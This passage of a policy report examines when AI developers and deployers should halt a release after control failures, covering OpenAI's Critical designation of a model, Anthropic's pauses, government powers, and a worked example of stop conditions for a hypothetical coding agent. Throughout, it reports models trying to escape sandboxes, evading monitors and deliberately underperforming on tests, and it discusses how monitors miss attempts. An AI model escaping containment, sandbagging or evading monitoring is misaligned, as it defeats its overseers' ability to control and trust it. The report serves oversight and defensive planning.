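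US guidance for deployers is mostly still in preparation. NIST, NSA and CISA say that deployers may also use their practices for handling incidents. Their definition of a control incident includes breaches of limits that the operator only implied, so a deployer can't dismiss a case just because no written rule forbade the action. The definition excludes actions the agent took on an attacker's instructions, including hidden ones, so a deployer would need to count those cases separately.

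In its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, which the US government now calls "Super Intelligence". NIST plans one set of controls for single agents and another for groups of agents. As of 20 October 2026, the project's page had only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work.

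Government institutes are also trying to agree on how to test agents. AISI describes a third joint exercise for this purpose, with participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya and South Korea. This work could eventually give deployers better methods, but it can't show whether their own permissions are safe.

The largest gap in the evidence is that deployers rarely publish how an agent behaved before and after an upgrade. Zang's figures cover only prompt injection. Without more before-and-after results, nobody can say how often an upgrade weakens a deployer's controls, or how many of the failures a staged introduction would catch.

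### Organisations that can't afford the tests

A small organisation may have no security team and no spare engineers to build a test copy of its systems. If only large companies can test upgrades properly, advice to do so is of little use to everyone else.

A much smaller test would still be useful. A firm could run each model five times on 20 blocked or impossible tasks. If it uses the same agent as the larger company, it should expect the new model to try to leave the sandbox about 13 times and the old one probably not at all, which is enough to notice the change in behaviour. At $3 each, the 200 runs would cost $600, plus the time to prepare the tasks and read the results. But even 100 runs without an escape couldn't rule out an escape rate of 3%, so the firm would learn more about how often the model tries to escape than about how well the sandbox holds.

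Shared tests reduce the work further. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) draws on tests by more than 30 companies. TechNode Global reports that Singapore has also tried sharing expertise, in a pilot that matched 16 specialist testers with 17 deployers. A shared collection could supply hidden instructions, broken tasks and planted credentials, but each firm would have to connect them to its own tools and permissions. Developers might also train on a public collection, which would inflate the results. Firms that use the same product with default settings can share results more safely than firms with custom harnesses.

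Narrower permissions are probably the best option for a firm that can do little testing. An agent without access to customer data can't leak it, whichever model it uses, and the firm only has to confirm that the access is closed. The agent becomes less useful, however, and employees may be tempted to paste the data in themselves.

The firm can also delay upgrading and let others discover the problems first. This works only if those others publish what they find, and Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of incident information among the main barriers to monitoring. An older model is also not always safer. In Anthropic's simulations, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 frequently tried to leave the sandbox. A firm loses little by waiting a few weeks, and an obvious fault may come to light in that time, but a firm that waits a year may be keeping the worse-behaved model.

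## When to halt a release and what must be shown before resuming

A deployer that loses confidence in a new model can go back to the old one. A developer has a harder choice, because the same model may be running in tests, in employees' tools and in customers' products while training continues on its successor. The developer can stop any of these without stopping the others, so a promise to "pause" means little unless the developer says which ones it will stop.

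| What stops | What this prevents | What can continue | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run | Further harm by one agent | Other runs of the same model | Anthropic's monitor ends runs that leave their scope |
| A test programme | Harm to outsiders from tests | Use of the model elsewhere | AISI's highest-risk cyber evaluations |
| Internal deployment | Harm through employees' use | Training and testing | OpenAI's long-running model |
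| A release | Harm through customers' use | Internal use | Anthropic's new frontier models |
| Further training | Harm during training, and a stronger model | Use of finished models | OpenAI's two-week pause |

Halting releases alone would have prevented little of the harm to outsiders in the summer of 2026, because most of it came from tests.

The developer also has to decide which findings will trigger a halt. A capability threshold gives the earliest warning because it applies as soon as a model can do something dangerous, even if every control has held. A failed control is evidence of a weakness in the developer's own defences and usually shows what needs repair. A severe incident is the hardest trigger to dispute, but it comes after the harm. A developer can also halt because it can't rule out a danger, for example when a test was flawed or too short. This last trigger is easy to neglect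 because nothing has visibly gone wrong.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, describes "canary evaluations", which give earlier warning that a control will fail. Testers let a model attack simpler and weaker versions of the controls, because a model that defeats the weak version may soon defeat the real one. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra in Sandbox Bench, a test with 22 targets modelled on software that runs agents' code, reads their files or filters their network traffic. Astra broke through 10 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke through one. OpenAI notes that further layers surround this software in its real systems, so the result doesn't show that Astra could escape those systems. But the jump from one target to 10 is a good reason to test the outer layers again before employees start using the model.

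### What "Critical" means

OpenAI's framework covers three areas of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It addresses only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds in each area. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

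A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- With suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a complete new attack strategy against a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

The framework then requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this clause lets OpenAI resume development once it has written these down. But a separate passage requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, so OpenAI must also put them in place.

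The framework doesn't contain those standards. Its appendix gives examples of safeguards only for the High level, and in 2025 OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. No revised version seems to have appeared before Astra's release, so outsiders had no published standard to check OpenAI's decision against.

### The pause in Astra's development

OpenAI's first halt followed the breach of Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its most advanced models in its research clusters from doing work in which they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a narrower and more secure way of running code. OpenAI then examined each kind of work separately and allowed it to resume once it was safe. Some work required further changes first.

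OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause covered some of Astra's training. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards.

Astra's test results were improving quickly, and on the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. It also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

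OpenAI gave slightly different accounts of what caused the delay. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Two weeks later, a spokesperson said that everything had stopped after the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI had then taken extra time, according to Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026). The dates suggest that the incident triggered the first halt and the finding about Astra prolonged and widened it. A capability threshold alone might therefore have led to a shorter pause.

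On 18 August, OpenAI had yet to move a significant amount of work with Astra to more secure systems, and it was moving safety research first. It estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra.

### The designation and the release

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) formally designated Astra as Critical, the first model the company had placed at that level. The most direct evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. Experts supervised the runs but could not give the model any ideas. Astra had the software's source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents. It escaped a widely used browser's sandbox in 29 hours, although that build turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official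 release took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

Other evidence was less clear. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but it may have memorised some answers in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded with another it recalled. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used these results to argue that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems and that Astra should be rated only High. Under its framework, OpenAI had to make an overall judgement, and it chose the more cautious reading.

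OpenAI released Astra two days later under several conditions. At first, only a small group of testers got its full cyber capabilities. According to Forlini, the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI trained the ordinary version to refuse more harmful requests. In tests, it refused 91.5% of prompts designed to get past its refusals, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also added the monitoring for misaligned behaviour that it had developed for internal use.

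OpenAI describes limits to each of these safeguards. Vetted users in its Daybreak Blue programme get a more permissive model, which completed 92% of requests to demonstrate an attack on a flaw, compared with 2.4% for the ordinary version. The safety of that access depends heavily on how well OpenAI vets them. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor stops it. For some requests from customers' own software, the monitor can raise an alert but can't pause the agent.

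OpenAI also released Astra knowing that the model could sometimes evade its monitors when told to. The framework sets no numerical limit on evasion, so this finding could not halt the release by itself. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, made a recommendation based on an internal report about the safeguards, and the company's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development depends on when the promise applied. Between 7 August and 1 September, the company had only said that it couldn't rule out the danger, and it continued some work under stricter controls. By the time it formally declared Astra Critical, it had new safeguards and had already restarted the large training run. One can fairly read this as compliance, because OpenAI prepared the safeguards before it resumed the riskiest work. But a developer that decides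 when to make the designation can wait until a halt is no longer necessary. A requirement that applies as soon as the developer can't rule out the danger would prevent this.

### Anthropic's retreat from a pause, and its later delays

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main policy on catastrophic risk, and withdrew a promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes the new policy's reason, which is that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on without strong ones.

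The argument assumes that rivals would continue, that they would be less careful, and that a careful developer reduces the danger by staying at the frontier. These assumptions are plausible for a long pause in training but much weaker for a halt of a few weeks to repair a sandbox, because an escape by Anthropic's own model would add to whatever harm its rivals cause.

Anthropic now also publishes goals with target dates in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. For example, by 1 January 2027 it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for sabotage and other problems. The roadmap doesn't make any of these goals a condition of release, so missing a date doesn't halt a release. Anthropic can also change the goals. In May it moved one security deadline from May to September, and in October it retired its main alignment goal in its existing form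 because it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It publishes these changes with its reasons, so outsiders can judge the changes, but publication doesn't prevent them.

In mid-August, Anthropic concluded in a risk report that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. OpenAI announced a pause four days later, which Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called a reversal of the two companies' usual roles. Anthropic's position soon changed, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow the growth of model capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up.

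Amodei (2026) announced three measures on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It would also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

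*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation that Anthropic delayed training because it had set a higher standard for the next generation of models than it could then meet. The standard was higher mainly for the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and for its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision, which makes it a rare example of a developer halting only because safeguards were missing.

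The 14-day wait is the measure most relevant to controls. Testing in Anthropic's earlier 24-hour window for Claude Mythos Preview missed the most worrying behaviours. Two weeks allows much longer runs and some repeated tests. But the wait applies only to research on capabilities, and a fixed period doesn't guarantee that anyone will finish the tests. The measure would be stronger if the model also had to pass the tests before the research began. Amodei describes the company's actions as first steps that it hopes to formalise, so Anthropic could still drop them more easily than a written rule.

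### Google DeepMind's safety cases

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, and combines them with early-warning tests meant to detect when a model is approaching one. Once a model reaches a critical capability level, the company has to write a safety case, an argument supported by evidence that it has made the risk acceptably low. A governance body within the company must find the case adequate before general release. For capabilities that could greatly speed up AI research, the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use.

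This sensibly blocks release until someone has made the case for it. OpenAI's rule for Critical models goes further by explicitly halting development. Anthropic has the weakest written commitment to stop, although in November it had halted more than its rules required. All three companies decide internally whether the evidence is good enough.

### What governments can stop

The European Union has the clearest legal power over releases. The European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the European market, as The Next Web reported in August 2026. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter sets criteria in advance for acceptable risk. If a model fails them, the developer must stop developing, selling or using it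 until the risk has been reduced. The developer may also have to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market.

In principle, this covers everything from training to sale. But developers choose their own criteria, subject to the Commission's scrutiny, and the Commission has only just begun to use its powers. Its inquiry into the summer's incidents may show how far those powers extend to models in testing.

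No US federal law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Amodei notes that the accord recommends steps similar to his own plan to place independent evaluators inside companies. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could find that a company had ignored its own rule for halting a release, but couldn't force the company to halt it.

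State laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which makes a voluntary promise partly enforceable. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies largely on published safety plans and incident reports.

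This gives developers some reason to promise less. OpenAI describes its practices in two documents, the Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The Preparedness Framework can go beyond what the law requires, so whether a state could enforce the promise to halt development may depend on whether a court treats that document as part of the company's legal commitments. A court could also order a halt without an AI-specific law, and California's attorney general has asked OpenAI to change its practices.

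Three major bills in Congress would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the bills had become law by 4 December.

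Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. He would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply to internal use, which a rule limited to releases would not cover.

### Stop conditions for the coding agent

None of these laws would specify when the hypothetical company should stop its coding agent, so the company writes down four conditions before the new model starts work.

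| Finding | What stops | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| An escape, or use of a planted credential | All work by the new model | The monitor, automatically |
| An action that could have caused severe harm, even if it failed | All work by the new model | Any engineer on duty |
| A test in which the monitor misses more than 5% of attempts | Expansion to more tasks | The head of security |
| Too little evidence to put expected escapes below 0.5 a year | The release | The head of security |

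The last condition covers dangers that the company can't rule out. Suppose the new model has made n attempts to leave the sandbox in tests and all have failed. By the rule of three, its success rate is below about 3/n. If the company expects A attempts a year, the upper limit is

escapes per year = A × 3/n.

The company expects 26 attempts a year, so it needs at least 156 failed attempts in testing to bring the limit down to 0.5. It has 260, which give a limit of 0.3, so the release can go ahead. With only 60 attempts, even if all had failed, the limit would have been 1.3 and the release would have had to wait for more tests.

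Suppose the new model has been in use for several months. On its 15th attempt to leave the sandbox, it gets out and reads files on a neighbouring server. The monitor stops all work by the new model, and the old model takes over. Some engineers argue that the disruption is not justified, since the files were harmless.

The company can check this with a rough calculation. Suppose the investigation takes three weeks, using the old model during that time costs $60,000 in delayed repairs, and an escape costs $1 million on average. Continuing makes sense only if the chance of another escape in those three weeks is below 6%. At 26 attempts a year, the company expects 1.5 attempts in that time. One success in 15 attempts suggests a success rate of about 7% per attempt, so the chance of another escape is about 10%, and stopping is the better choice. The company should make this calculation before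 the first incident, because afterwards people will choose their estimates to suit the answer they want.

The company can resume the release only if the head of security and a manager who doesn't depend on the agent's output both agree. If they disagree, the old model stays in place.

### The evidence needed to resume

The company first has to find the cause. It rebuilds the situation in its copied environment and runs the new model 40 times. The model escapes in 12 of those runs, or 30%, so the copy contains whatever made the escape possible. The engineers trace the escape to a service that trusts any request from inside the sandbox, and they repair that service.

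After the repair, the testers repeat the runs. If the repair had done nothing and the model still escaped in 30% of runs, ten runs without an escape would happen only about 3% of the time (0.7^10 ≈ 0.03). Ten clean runs are therefore good evidence that the repair had some effect, but bringing the upper limit on the escape rate below 1% takes about 300 clean runs.

A repair that passes this test may have blocked only one escape route. The company therefore writes 20 variants of the test with other services, files and tasks, and runs each 15 times. In this invented example, the model escapes in six of the 300 runs, all through a second service that has the same fault because the services share one set of permissions. The engineers separate the permissions and repeat both sets of tests. They then rerun the three rounds of the original test plan in case the repair has weakened something else.

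OpenAI's package server, which agents got through by a new route soon after its repair, shows why the variants are needed.

Sometimes the company won't be able to reproduce the escape. Forty runs without an escape would still be consistent with an escape rate of about 7%, and nobody would know what to repair. Removing the access that the agent used would then be safer than waiting a few weeks and calling the problem solved, even if the removal makes the agent less useful.

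After the tests, the new model returns to a small share of the work. The company should measure this stage by the number of obstacles the model meets rather than by weeks, because a month could pass without any. It can create obstacles in real but harmless tasks by withdrawing a software package or letting a password expire. If the model still tries to get past 13% of obstacles, planting 100 will produce about 13 attempts. If all 13 trigger an alert, the monitor's miss rate is probably below about 21%. This is weak evidence on its own, but it comes from the live system, which the test copy may not match exactly.

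### How people and models could game the rule

Once the company writes down these conditions, people who want the release to resume could try to meet them without making the sandbox secure. Engineers could adjust the sandbox until it passes the 40 reconstructed runs. The company can make this less likely by hiding the variants from the people who make the repair. Engineers could also describe an escape as a configuration error, which the company can make less likely by defining an escape as any access outside the sandbox, whatever the cause.

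A stop rule can also discourage testing. If every escape halts the release, a team under pressure may run fewer attempts. The condition on expected escapes counters this, because running fewer attempts raises the upper limit of the estimate, and a team that runs too few can't meet the condition.

The model may distort the result by deliberately performing badly, as Astra could do undetected in some of OpenAI's tests. For such cases, OpenAI's framework requires either a method that overcomes the behaviour or a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. A cautious estimate will halt the release of some safe models, but the alternative is to trust a score that the model may have deliberately lowered.

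Vaguer rules don't solve the problem, because a developer can almost always argue that it has "sufficiently" reduced a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework doesn't make clear how much assurance safeguards must provide. Judgement did help in Astra's case, since a strict count of the systems the model had broken into might have delayed the designation. The company with the coding agent can keep this advantage by letting its managers stop a release that meets the numerical criteria, but not approve one that fails them.

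### Whether a halt helps rivals

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on the grounds that less careful rivals would continue. OpenAI's framework has a narrower version of the same idea. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

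The objection gets stronger as the halt gets longer. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it said it couldn't rule out Critical capability. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A four-week delay uses up part of such a lead, while a pause of several years would use up all of it.

Short halts also add up. OpenAI released Sol in July, Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If each release needed a four-week halt, the company would spend nearly half its time waiting, unless it tested earlier and in parallel with other work. That delay gives developers a reason to build better containment before they need it.

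Other critics instead think these halts are far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, longer than any American lead. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project therefore want a pause as soon as possible and an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. They estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

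That estimate concerns progress across the whole field. A halt to repair a broken control is meant only to keep one model from harming people while the control doesn't work, which it can achieve whatever rivals do. The objection is even weaker for the company with the coding agent, because it has an old model to use in the meantime and its competitors' choices don't make its sandbox any safer.

### Developers as judges of their own models

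OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can reject the group's advice or decide without it. A board committee can review leadership's decisions, and the full board can reverse them. This lets the company act quickly, but the people responsible for its revenue also decide whether to delay its products.

Events in 2026 made this concern seem more than theoretical. In late July, safety experts suggested that the models in the Hugging Face breach might already have crossed the Critical line, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI continued to rate Sol as High. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

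OpenAI's handling of Astra counts in its favour. The company applied its highest rating to the unreleased model, delayed the release and accepted large costs, although it could have used Irregular's results as an excuse not to. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign and argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. But Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. One good decision made under public scrutiny, a month after a serious breach, doesn't show what a company would decide without that pressure.

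Outside evaluators can reduce the problem if they have enough access and are allowed to publish their disagreement. They should see the stop conditions before the tests begin, so that the developer can't change the conditions to fit the results. The company with the coding agent could pay an outside tester to write the 20 variants and report the results directly to the company's board. The tester would still depend on the company for access and payment. A regulator with the power to block a release would not depend on the developer for either, but it would need staff who can understand the evidence in the weeks before a release. The United States doesn't have such a regulator yet.
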